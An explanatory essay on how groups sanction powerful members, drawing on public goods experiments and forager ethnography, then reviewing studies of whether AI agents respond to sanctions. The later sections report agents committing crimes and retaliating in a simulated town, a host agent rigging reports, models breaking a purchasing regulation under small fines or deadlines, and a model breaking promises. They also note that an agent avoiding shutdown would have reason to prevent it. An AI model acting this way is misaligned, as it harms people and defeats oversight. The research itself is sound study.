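In these experiments, players got their power by chance, and everyone knew it. Companies and officials usually claim to have earned theirs, which may affect whether others are willing to sanction them. In *Luck or merit?*, Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues (2025) gave some players more money to start with and let groups vote on a costly central mechanism for punishing free riders. The poorer players stood to gain from penalties large enough to deter free riding, but voted for them only when the inequality was due to luck. The players differed in wealth rather than punishing power, but if the same attitude extends to power, people may be less willing to punish a successful AI company than a player who was randomly given the strong role.

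The stakes were also tiny. A strong player's fine was worth 24 pence in the 2015 experiment and 12 pence in 2016, and players knew that nothing worse could happen. Bone and colleagues contrast this with a female cleaner fish, for whom provoking a larger male could be fatal. They also note that players could not escalate from small fines to large ones. The instructions called the weak and strong players "type 1" and "type 2", and they note that these labels may not have made anyone feel dominant or subordinate. Weak players might have been much more submissive if they could have lost their jobs by fighting. The results on retaliation are therefore a poor guide to how people respond to someone who can do them serious harm.

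The strong and immune players could not change the rules of the game, for example by altering the return on contributions, hiding their own contributions or deciding who else could punish. Real power often includes such abilities, and people use them. In another repeated social dilemma, a randomly chosen member could replace one of the others after every ten rounds. Cooperation generally rose, but almost half of the people with this power became extortioners, who made the others cooperate while cooperating less themselves. A company that can remove critics from a platform it runs has a similar advantage.

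### What others can withhold

The pairs experiments complicate the conclusion that groups can cope with unequal power as long as nobody is completely immune. A weak player's fine took only 1 unit in a round, while defecting on a cooperative partner gained 2. By the deterrence condition, a weak player's fines could not deter a strong partner, even if the weak player punished every time. Yet strong players with weak partners cooperated in 78 percent of rounds in the 2015 study.

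The strong players had another reason to cooperate, because they would meet the same partner again. A weak player who could not impose an adequate fine could still stop cooperating, and the strong player would then lose the benefit of that cooperation until it resumed. This sanction depends on whether the strong player needs something the weak one can withhold, not on punishing power.

If the Lausanne experiment followed its plan, the immune players never met the same people twice, so nobody they exploited could withhold anything from them later. In the network experiment the groups were fixed, but the other three players could make the immune player worse off only by contributing less to the common pot, and they would have hurt each other too.

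These experiments do not test what happens when an immune player depends on one particular partner. They do suggest considering both how large a fine a group can impose and what it can withhold from one member without punishing everyone else. Customers can withhold payments from a company that sells access to an AI model, even if they cannot fine it. They have much less to withhold from an untraceable agent that uses free software and public information, because closing off either would shut out everyone else who uses it.

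## Pooling and delegating the power to punish

A group may have enough power to deter a strong rule-breaker and still not use it, because each member would rather leave punishment to someone else. Second-order free riders, who cooperate but let others pay for punishment, often outnumber the people who punish. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues ran the same experiment in seven European laboratories and found that only about 20 percent of people who contributed 15 or more of their 20 units also punished those who gave little. The share ranged from 16 percent in Zurich to 30 percent in Bologna.

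A few volunteers may be enough to discipline an ordinary free rider but not a strong one. Suppose each of ten people can take 10 units from a rule-breaker. If only two act, they take 20, which is more than a free rider gained in the Zurich game. But a rule-breaker who stands to gain 50 is still 30 ahead, even though all ten together could have taken 100. The two who acted are also the obvious targets for revenge. Kamei and Putterman found that groups rarely solve this problem by punishing members who don't punish, so groups need another way to share the task.

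### Acting only when enough others join

People can agree to punish a target on the condition that enough of them take part, so that nobody has to face it alone. Workers do this when they vote before going on strike, and customers do it when they pledge to boycott a company once 10,000 others have signed. If the target can do 30 units of harm in revenge, a lone punisher may suffer all of it, while ten punishers suffer 3 each on average.

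Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles published a mathematical model of this kind of punishment in 2010. In the model, members signal that they are willing to punish, and they go ahead only if enough of them do. Each punisher loses less as more people join. Willing punishers also lose little while they are few, because they don't punish without enough signals, so coordinated punishment can spread even if it starts out rare.

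In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) built a model in which people could also coordinate to punish cooperators. Coordinated punishment of free riders still emerged, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited its stability. Neither model shows how many people would keep a promise to join in once a powerful target had threatened them.

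### A fund that pays for punishment

Members can also pay for punishment in advance. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of fund that have sustained cooperation in experiments. With pool punishment, fines get larger as members pay in more. A "hired gun" punishes only if members have raised a set amount.

A fund can protect cooperators by fining only free riders. But some funds cost money even when everyone cooperates, and members who don't pay into them benefit as much as those who do, which is second-order free riding again. Gross and colleagues report that cooperation is particularly stable when the fund also fines people who did not pay into it, and that participants tend to vote for such funds.

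The fines can be very small. James Andreoni and Laura Gee tested a hired gun that fined only the lowest contributor, and just enough to make that person wish they had been second lowest. With a return of 0.4, someone who gives 5 units when the next lowest gives 10 gains 0.6 × 5 = 3 units by giving less, so a fine slightly above 3 is enough. Contributions rise because everyone tries to avoid being the lowest contributor. But when a single strong member gives nothing and everyone else gives 20, the fine can't be reduced this way, because it has to exceed that member's full gain of 12 units.

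The groups that most need a strong fund or official may be the least willing to create one. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, groups of people who were not inclined to cooperate tended not to vote for heavier penalties, even though they gained far more from strong punishment than cooperative groups did.

### Letting members choose who punishes

A group can instead hand its power to punish to a member it trusts. Gross and colleagues tested this with 350 students in Maastricht, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Each player had 20 units per round and got back 0.3 units for each unit they contributed, so keeping all 20 earned them 14 units more than contributing them all. Everyone started with a punishing power of 1 and could assign up to 10 punishment points at a cost of 1 unit each.

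At power 1, no member could cancel a free rider's gain alone, because a member's maximum of 10 points took only 10 units. But in some groups, members could give any part of their power to others. If three members gave all of theirs to a fourth, that person had a power of 4 and could cancel the gain with 4 points. This reduced the cost of a sufficient fine from 14 units to 4, and only one person had to be willing to punish. Pooling power this way therefore helps a group that could deter a rule-breaker but doesn't. The most that the four could take from a free rider was still 40 units, so pooling is no use to a group whose combined power is too small.

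In 27 groups, members could reallocate their power every round. In 16 groups, everyone's power stayed at 1. Members of the remaining 27 groups couldn't reallocate power either, but the experimenters matched each of these groups with one that could and copied its transfers member by member.

Contributions started at about half the endowment in all three conditions. They then rose slightly in the groups that chose and fell in the groups with fixed power and those with copied transfers, whose trends did not differ significantly. The clearest evidence that choice mattered is that earnings grew significantly faster in the groups that chose than in those with copied transfers.

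Concentrating power was therefore not enough. In a group with copied transfers, the most powerful member could easily be a free rider who happened to have the same position as a trusted punisher in the other group. People may also respond better to a punisher they chose themselves, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from the benefit of having a suitable punisher.

Members gave more power to people who had contributed at least the average in the first round, and to people who had punished free riders in the second, before anyone knew that power would become transferable. Those who gave power away had mostly punished less than average. In effect, second-order free riders gave others the power to do the punishing they were avoiding, and the others did not punish them for it. Contributions also rose when power became more concentrated, so the threat of punishment had an effect separate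 from that of actual fines.

The more power members held, the less they tended to earn, because they contributed more than others and also paid to punish, so money was evidently not their only motive. But they could not refuse the power, and some may have used it because they felt others expected them to. The role also brought none of the usual privileges of power, such as a larger share of the common pot, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if they had such privileges.

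Cooperation increased in 17 of the 27 groups that could choose and decreased in the other ten. The two sets of groups started with similar contributions and transferred similar amounts of power for most of the game. The successful groups increasingly gave that power to the member who had been most willing to punish free riders, while the others spread it among their members. This is only a correlation, and groups may find it easier to agree on a punisher when cooperation is already going well.

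### Moving to a group with sanctions

People can also accept sanctions by choosing which group to join. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants play 30 rounds in groups of 12. At the start of every round, each person joined one of two communities. Members of one could reward each other or punish each other at power 3, while members of the other could do neither. Each community had its own pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared among its members.

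In the first round, 36.9 percent of participants chose the community with sanctions, and they earned less than people in the other community. By the last round, 92.9 percent chose it. Its members were then contributing 19.3 of their 20 units, compared with 3.2 in the other community, and earning 51.4 units, compared with 41.9.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. In five of them, the results met all three criteria the team had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 percent chose sanctions in the last round. In both Oxford and Warsaw, the higher earnings in the community with sanctions could have been due to chance. The initial reluctance to choose sanctions did not reappear, as more than half of the participants in every laboratory chose them from the start.

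These communities used ordinary peer punishment, and it worked even though most high contributors left the punishing to others. But free riders who stayed outside got nothing from those communities' pots, so they had a strong reason to join and accept the rules. A company that benefits from public research or public trust in its industry whether or not it signs an industry agreement has much less reason to submit to one.

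### Making punishers earn the right

A group can also give the power to punish to whoever contributes most. *Enforcing Cooperation in Public Goods Games* reports a test of this rule in which 276 people at the University of Trento played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. The endowment and the prices for punishment were the same as in Zurich.

| Who could punish | Average contribution, out of 20 |
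|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.3 |
| One random member, drawn each round | 9.0 |
| The top contributor in each round | 13.3 |
| The top contributor, for four rounds at a time | 8.8 |
| One random member, who could not punish the top contributor | 7.8 |

People probably gave more under the third rule because they were competing for the chance to punish, rather than to gain the top contributor's immunity from punishment. Top contributors were also immune under the rule in the last row of the table, but contributions there were no higher than with an ordinary random punisher.

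Not all of them wanted that chance for the good of the group. People who won the power for four rounds contributed 18.3 units on average in the round that decided who got it, but only 6.0 in the other three. About 45 percent of the punishment under that rule was antisocial, compared with 20 percent when everyone could punish. The one-round rule evidently worked because punishers had to earn the power again every round. Most of the rules were tested with only 14 groups, and results varied widely between groups, but the difference between one round and four is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance.

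*Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* found that choosing a single punisher at random sustained cooperation as well as letting everybody punish, but in experiments by Carpenter and colleagues and by Nosenzo and Sefton, it sustained less.

### Officials who exempt themselves

An official keeps the power to punish for longer and uses it on everyone's behalf. Kamei and Putterman quote John Locke, who thought people would want such an official because offenders resist, which makes punishment "dangerous, and frequently destructive, to those who attempt it". But an official who is safe from the people they punish can also stop following the rules.

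Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, studied this with 384 people in Bonn, who played 30 rounds in groups of four. In each group, only one randomly chosen member could punish, and that member kept the role throughout. Punishers received a separate budget each round, which they could spend only on fines, at power 1. The return was 0.5, so a player gained 10 units by contributing nothing. A budget of 30 could cancel the gains of three free riders, while a budget of 120 could always wipe out everyone else's earnings. Members saw each person's contribution in half of the groups and only the total in the others.

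Hoeft and Mill count a fine as abuse when the punisher contributed less than the person fined. In the table below, the amount of abuse is the gap between the highest contribution that the punisher fined and the punisher's own contribution, averaged over all rounds.

| Punisher's budget | What members saw | Punishers who abused their power at least once | Average amount of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
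| 30 | Total only | 88% | 7.2 |
| 30 | Each contribution | 83% | 5.8 |
| 120 | Total only | 83% | 8.5 |
| 120 | Each contribution | 79% | 4.0 |

Overall, 83.3 percent of punishers abused their power at least once. This threshold is low, since a punisher who gave 14 and once fined someone who gave 15 would count. But the punishers who abused their power did so in about half of the rounds or more, depending on the condition, and in most conditions the abuse grew over time.

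Letting members see each contribution reduced abuse by punishers with the large budget, even though members could do little with the information except contribute less themselves. Shame may explain the reduction. Transparency made no clear difference on average when punishers had the small budget. Hoeft and Mill had predicted that it would work less well on the more powerful punishers, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

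The punishers in Maastricht behaved much better, but under different conditions. Other members had chosen them and could withdraw their power in the next round, and the punishers paid for punishment themselves. The Trento results suggest that the length of the appointment matters. Election alone doesn't prevent abuse. *Enforcing Cooperation in Public Goods Games* describes a programme in Ethiopia in which 56 groups manage shared forests and elect leaders for at least five years. When Kosfeld and Rustagi tested these leaders in an experiment, some punished people who had contributed everything they had.

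*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* points out that real societies with more corruption tend to have less cooperation and lower wellbeing. This correlation doesn't establish which causes which, but it gives no support to the theory that societies should do well under a corrupt minority that cheats but punishes others for cheating.

### Bribing the punisher

A punisher can also take bribes in exchange for not punishing. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (2018) describes an experiment that Muthukrishna and three colleagues ran in Canada with 274 people in groups of four to seven. Players received 10 points each round, and a randomly chosen leader could use tax money to punish them. In some rounds, players could also offer points to the leader, who then decided whether to accept each player's offer, punish that player or do nothing.

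The possibility of bribery reduced contributions by 25 percent. Leaders with power 3 had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe as leaders with power 1. When the return on contributions was low, stronger leaders increased contributions if bribery was impossible and reduced them if it was possible.

A leader gets only a fraction of each point in the common pot but all of a bribe. In the groups with a low return of 0.3, a player who contributed all 10 points earned the leader 3. If that player instead gave the leader a bribe of 4 and contributed nothing, the leader got 1 point more, the player ended up with 6 points instead of 3, and everyone else got 3 points less each. Strong leaders can also demand bribes by punishing people who don't pay.

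All players had the same 10 points, so the experiment did not test whether richer people bribe more. But similar arithmetic suggests that they can overcome safeguards that work on others. Suppose that an official can make a member contribute, and would do so unless bribed. A bribe can leave both of them better off if:

member's gain from breaking the rule > official's loss from the violation + chance of exposure × penalty for the official

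In a group with a return of 0.4, a member who owes 20 units gains 12 by not paying, and the official, who also shares in the pot, loses 8. If the official faces no penalty for taking a bribe, any bribe between 8 and 12 units benefits both. If taking one carries a 20 percent chance of losing a post worth 50 units, the expected penalty is 10, so the official needs a bribe of at least 18, which is more than the member would pay.

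Now suppose that the member owes 200 units. By not paying, the member gains 120 and the official loses 80. The official also faces the same expected penalty of 10, so any bribe between 90 and 120 benefits both. To deter bribery, the penalty or the chance of exposure has to grow with the amount at stake. Outside officials are cheaper to bribe, because they have no share in the pot to lose. With an expected penalty of 10, they would profit from any bribe above 10, so even the member who gains only 12 could bribe them.

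Bribery is a concern in inspections of AI companies because an inspector's salary is tiny compared with what a company might gain from a favourable report. The payment could be legal, such as an offer of a well-paid job. Muthukrishna also compares lobbying and campaign funding to bribes.

Publishing what leaders did increased contributions when the leaders were strong or the return was high, but not to the level of groups without bribery. When leaders were weak and the return was low, full transparency made no difference, and revealing only the leader's own contribution made matters worse. Muthukrishna suggests that people who see everyone else giving little and paying bribes conclude that they would be foolish not to do the same. Paying punishers for each fine is not an easy solution, since people shared less when Alam and Rai tried it.

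### Whether people punish like this outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala doubts that costly punishment by individuals explains much cooperation in real life. His 2012 article *Reciprocity*, to which several other researchers published replies, distinguishes two views of why people cooperate. On one view, people cooperate because it benefits them in the long run, and they deter free riders in ways that require little sacrifice. On the other, they are willing to make sacrifices to punish free riders even when they have nothing to gain, as the laboratory experiments seem to show.

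Guala accepts that people have this second motive, but finds little evidence that it sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. In historical cases, institutions usually coordinate punishment and make it less burdensome for those who punish. Members of small societies tend to gossip about offenders, ridicule them or avoid them. This places little burden on each person, particularly when everyone does it.

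Some replies disputed Guala's reading of the evidence, while others agreed that there was little evidence. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared forests and fisheries, pointed to experiments in which people could talk and agree on their own rules as well as punish. In his response, *Strong reciprocity is real*, Guala (2012) stressed that nobody had rigorously measured the costs and benefits of punishment in the field. Without such measurements, neither Guala nor his critics can establish whether individual punishment sustains cooperation.

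The Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa, are a difficult case for both sides. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported that Turkana men sometimes beat members of their own age group who had deserted a raiding party. These beatings are much harsher than gossip, but the men discuss them first and act together. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* cites the Turkana as evidence that people can punish free riders collectively without some having more power than others.

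### How foragers restrain would-be dominators

Deserters are usually no stronger than the people who punish them. The closest historical evidence on sanctioning the strong comes from *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), in which the anthropologist Christopher Boehm compared reports on hunter-gatherers and other small societies. Boehm argues that these societies are egalitarian because their weaker members jointly dominate any strong member who tries to dominate them. He calls this a "reverse dominance hierarchy".

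They usually begin with criticism and ridicule. If this fails, they may ignore the person's orders, shun him, or move camp and leave him behind. In extreme cases they kill him. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded such a killing among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, of a man named /Twi who had already killed others. After a first attack wounded him, the men of the community shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears. Because they acted together, they shared the responsibility, and no one person stood out as a target for revenge.

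Boehm also describes groups that delegated the killing to a close relative of the offender, who was least likely to suffer for it because the family would not take revenge on one of its own. In a reply to Guala, Boehm notes that relatives of the offender often stay out of such killings, and argues that people who stay out because of their position in the group are not necessarily free riders.

The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropologists rarely witnessed these killings and often relied on what people told them years later. Successful attempts to stop a bully probably become well-known stories more often than failed ones. Many of these societies were also egalitarian mainly among adult men.

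Even so, the accounts suggest that collective action against a strong person required rough physical equality and a chance for the others to talk without him. The strongest man in a camp could not defeat several others armed with spears or poisoned arrows, and he had to sleep. Talking without him let each person find out whether the others would join before taking a risk.

Finally, they needed a shared grievance. A violent bully threatened nearly every household in the camp, so few people had reason to defend him. A powerful AI company is less likely to face such united opposition, because many of its customers, employees and investors benefit from what it does, even if it harms others.

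## Whether AI agents respond to sanctions

Members of a foragers' camp could threaten a bully's body, family and place in the group, and students in the punishment experiments could lose money. An AI agent may have nothing comparable to lose, and it may have no record of a penalty when it next faces the same choice. The deterrence condition assumes that the target counts a penalty as a loss, so researchers have to check whether this is true of AI agents before they can work out how large a penalty should be.

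### What a sanction needs from its target

A sanction can work only if the target has something at stake, still has some record of the penalty when it next faces the choice, and then acts differently.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) defines having a stake in something as acting differently when someone affects or threatens it. This definition depends only on behaviour and leaves open whether the agent feels anything, so it can be applied to a person, a dog or a language model. An agent that behaves the same way whether or not its points are at risk has no stake in them, even if the rules of the game treat points as money.

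Some stakes come from the prompt. An operator who tells an agent to earn as many points as possible gives it a stake in points, but only while that instruction is in the prompt. Other stakes come from training on human writing, which can leave a model acting as though approval or survival mattered to it. Anagnou and Salge call these emulated stakes. They cite an experiment by Bito and others in which models voted in a simulated meeting after hearing their peers argue for the other option. Five of the six models sided with their peers more often when the ballot carried their name or when the vote would count in a performance review. A model can evidently act as though it had standing to lose, which a sanction could threaten.

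The need for a record follows from how *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines a sanction. In this theory, people decide much as a language model does, by completing a pattern of what a person like them does in a situation like theirs. A sanction is information that expresses approval or disapproval and makes an act more or less likely once somebody has heard or remembered it. The target can be someone else, so gossip about a stranger's disgrace can change what the listener does.

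The theory is about people, but the definition fits AI agents well, because they too act on the text available to them. An agent's record of a sanction is either in the current conversation or in notes that its software adds to later prompts. If neither mentions the sanction, it cannot affect what the agent does next.

A low score in training needs no such record, because it changes the model itself. Anagnou and Salge count such training as an unusual form of social pressure, because the developer gives the model its stake in the score as well as imposing the penalty. After training ends, the model keeps the habit but gets no more scores. Customers, volunteers and other companies' agents cannot retrain a model that misbehaves, so they can only impose a penalty and make sure the agent reads about it.

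Finally, the agent's conduct has to change, which is easy to confuse with a change in what it writes. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise and promise to do better, then carry on as before. If harsher sanctions produce only longer apologies, they don't affect anything the agent has a stake in. The apology in the matplotlib incident is hard to interpret for this reason.

### What an agent could lose

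To do its work, an AI agent often depends on things that other people control.

| Penalty | When it could deter the agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A fine on a budget the agent spends | The agent acts to protect the budget | The operator refills it |
| Losing a tool or a permission | The agent needs it to finish its task | Another tool does the same job |
| A ban from a website or marketplace | The agent cannot do its work elsewhere | The agent returns under a new account |
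| A worse rating | Others check ratings before dealing with the agent | A new identity starts with a clean record |
| Public criticism | The agent reads it and acts as though approval mattered | Its next session has no record of it |
| Shutdown or replacement by another model | The agent acts to stay in operation | The operator starts a new copy |

An agent that complied to avoid being shut down would also have a reason to prevent people from shutting it down.

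Taking away an agent's tool or account makes some offences impossible, so a fall in offences after a ban is weak evidence that the agent responded to the ban. A better test is how the agent behaves while it can still offend, which is what most experiments so far have measured.

### Language models in public goods games

The strongest public models in December 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the experiments described here used models that strong, and some used models more than two years old.

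*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each to keep or contribute. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to take 3 from another member or to give that member 1. Some of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

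| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of choices for the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
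| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, contributed less than the others, but it is less clear that reasoning was the cause. They differ from the rest in other ways too, and o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. The researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini on its high setting, compared with five for each of the others.

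Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas the people in the original experiment punished about 1.7 times for each reward. GPT-4o kept contributing although its copies hardly ever fined one another, so fines cannot explain its cooperation. Because fines were so rare, the experiment gives little evidence about how a model behaves after a fine.

In a recorded explanation, o1-mini reasoned that it would earn the most by contributing nothing in the group without sanctions, which had no way to enforce cooperation. This hints at how the model treats the threat of sanctions, because a selfish person who took them seriously might also avoid the group that used them. However, this was only one example, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. All of these models came out in 2024 or January 2025, so they are roughly two years behind today's strongest.

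*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) directly compares the game with and without punishment. The agents played the same game as the students in Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's 16 cities, in groups of four at power 3. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens but did not raise the models' contributions.

| Players | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, with punishment |
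|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 |

The models also showed almost no retaliation. The amount an agent lost to fines in one round barely correlated with the amount it fined others in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12). Several of the smaller models fined high contributors more than low ones. Two of them did this in the first round, before anyone had received a fine, so revenge does not explain the pattern. The largest model mostly fined low contributors. Teo treats the results on whom the models fined as unsettled because they changed with model size and the wording of the instructions.

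This does not prove that models ignore punishment. People's contributions had collapsed to 3 tokens without punishment, so they had a lot of room to rise. The models' contributions had not collapsed, and the 7-billion-parameter model already gave 15.6 of its 20 tokens, so it could not have given 12 more. Giving less was also a sensible response to fines where they fell mainly on generous players.

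The agents may also not have known when they were fined. The published prompts that ask an agent for its contribution list past contributions and earnings but never mention fines. If the agents saw nothing else, they could have detected a fine only by noticing that they had earned less than the pot should have paid them, which is a lot to expect of a small model. The software also recorded a zero whenever it could not read a punishment decision, so the models may have chosen to punish more than the results show.

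The Qwen 2.5 models, released in September 2024, are the weakest in any of the experiments. Even the 32-billion-parameter version was mid-sized at the time.

An older experiment with a different game suggests that the choice of model matters. In this game about giving to others, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used costly punishment sparingly and ended up slightly better off, while copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that they lost resources (Vallinder and Hughes, as summarised by Anagnou and Salge).

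### A manager who can punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that some models respond to sanctions. Groups of five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, and in some groups one agent was a manager. The manager saw what each member gave and could spend 10 tokens a round on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the member punished.

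Without a manager or any communication, copies of Grok 3 contributed something in 16 percent of their decisions, and copies of Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, the Grok 3 copies contributed every time, and the Qwen Plus copies contributed in 56 to 76 percent of decisions, depending on how the group got its manager.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of punishment, because the groups with managers could also talk. In groups without a manager, talking alone raised Grok 3's contribution rate from 4.5 to 95 percent and Qwen Plus's to 62 percent. The numbers also vary between runs. When the researchers repeated the condition with no manager and no talking, Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 55.5 percent of decisions, compared with 96 percent the first time.

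Groups that mixed different models provide a fairer test, since their members could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, members contributed in 99 to 100 percent of decisions in all six mixes. Without one, the only mix that excluded Qwen Plus did almost as well, while the contribution rate in the other five was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower. In the unmanaged mixes that included both Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, those two models drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. The manager evidently made a difference, but we cannot tell how much of it came from punishment and how much from rewards.

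Qwen Plus also kept breaking its promises about how much it would contribute, even when a manager had made it contribute more.

The other models in these groups were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. The paper describes all six as frontier models, but GPT-4o was two years old when the researchers ran the games in June 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably the strongest of the six, is now more than a year old.

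### A simulated town with a persistent offender

Public goods games allow only a few moves, but the ten agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) could work, talk, vote and commit crimes in a simulated town. The researchers rebuilt the town from material that the company Emergence AI had published about its own simulation, in which a town of Grok agents turned violent and lost all its inhabitants within four days. Agents could punch, intimidate or steal from one another, or set fire to buildings. Crimes could earn an agent Influence, a score that determined its pay for work.

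In the main test of sanctions, any victim or witness could report a crime, and the offender lost Influence if the report succeeded. Reports succeeded 42 percent of the time in the half of the runs that relied on witnesses, and 92 percent of the time in the half where a tamper-proof record of every action decided the outcome.

One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The typical gap between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. Each agent took one turn an hour, so Anchor usually offended again at its next opportunity. Sanctioned agents offended again after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time remained to offend.

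Under the deterrence condition, the sanctions were too small to stop a calculating offender. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation, the most common crime, gained the offender 80 points of Influence, while a successful report took away 210. But agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report had succeeded, the expected loss would have been 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points. When reports relied on witnesses, the expected loss was about 34 points. For the expected loss to match the gain, agents would have had to report 38 percent of crimes under the tamper-proof record and 78 percent when they relied on witnesses.

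Anchor probably wasn't weighing gains against losses, though. Its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its recorded reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a loss. In an earlier set of runs, turning off the effects of Influence did not clearly change the amount of crime. By Anagnou and Salge's test, then, the sanctions took away something Anchor had no stake in.

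The other nine agents, by contrast, committed 28 crimes in the runs that relied on witnesses and 11 in the runs with the tamper-proof record. In an earlier study, where agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, the nine committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 with witnesses and 9 with the record. Too few reports succeeded in that study for the sanctions themselves to explain much of the fall. The prompts told every agent how enforcement worked, and reading this may have been enough to deter the nine. The pattern is only suggestive, because each condition had just five runs and results differed widely between runs.

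Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe as retribution. These crimes look like counter-punishment, which was absent from Teo's games, but Anchor attacked others so often that some of its victims were bound to have reported it. The paper does not compare how often Anchor attacked agents who had reported it with how often it attacked those who had not.

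In a further study, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the town, keep the only log and judge every report. When this host was honest, no crimes took place. In other runs, the researchers programmed it to cheat for its own agents, who included Anchor. The host let through 71 crimes, all by Anchor, and upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. It also had its own agents file 55 false reports against innocent members of the other organisations, and upheld them all. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same 55 reports all failed.

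The victims kept appealing to the dishonest host. Agents from the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. They did not retaliate more than under the honest host, and nobody proposed expelling any of the host's agents, though the rules allowed it. People in the same position might have given up on the host or turned against it, but two simulated days is a short time to lose faith in an institution.

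Across these studies, blocking forbidden acts in advance worked far more reliably than punishing them afterwards.

All ten agents ran on one model, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 that answers without step-by-step reasoning. Released earlier in 2026, it is newer than most of the models in the other experiments but well behind today's strongest. The main offender was instructed to seek conflict, which makes this a hard but narrow test of sanctions. The researchers designed CoordX, the record-keeping system that performed best, so they had an interest in the result. They registered their predictions in advance and published every run, which limits how far that interest could have affected the results.

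### Fines that agents only read about

The nine law-abiding agents in the town may have responded to a description of the penalties. In August 2026, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* by Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested such descriptions directly. Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so complying cost the company an extra $2,400. Some prompts also mentioned a fine, but the company in the story would pay it, and nobody ever fined the agent itself.

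When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the model chose one only 34 percent of the time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it again chose one every time.

The deterrence condition explains why the two fines had different effects. An unlikely fine of $2,400 costs less on average than the $2,400 saved by a violation, while a fine of $7,200 makes violation unprofitable once the chance of paying it exceeds one in three. The condition does not explain why the model complied when the prompt mentioned no fine. A small fine can lead people to treat a duty as something they can pay to avoid, and Okamoto and colleagues compare the model's behaviour to a study in which more parents collected their children late after daycare centres began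 to fine them for it.

The twelve models did not all behave this way. When the prompt commanded them to follow the rule, five models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, complied every time despite the small fine, while Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100 to 48 percent. The fine's effect also depended on how the rule was worded. When the prompt merely said that the regulation existed, adding the small fine lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 60 to 8 percent. Each figure is based on at most 25 attempts, so small differences mean little, but these are far too large to be chance.

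Under the same mild wording and small fine, telling the agent that another company had paid a fine also raised compliance sharply, from 8 to 92 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. This fits Leibo and colleagues' definition of a sanction, since the penalty changed the conduct of an agent that only heard about it. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, barely reacted.

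An employee's urgent deadline could undo these effects, so a penalty's influence depends on what else is in the prompt. With the mild wording and the small fine, the deadline reduced compliance to 9 percent or less in every model.

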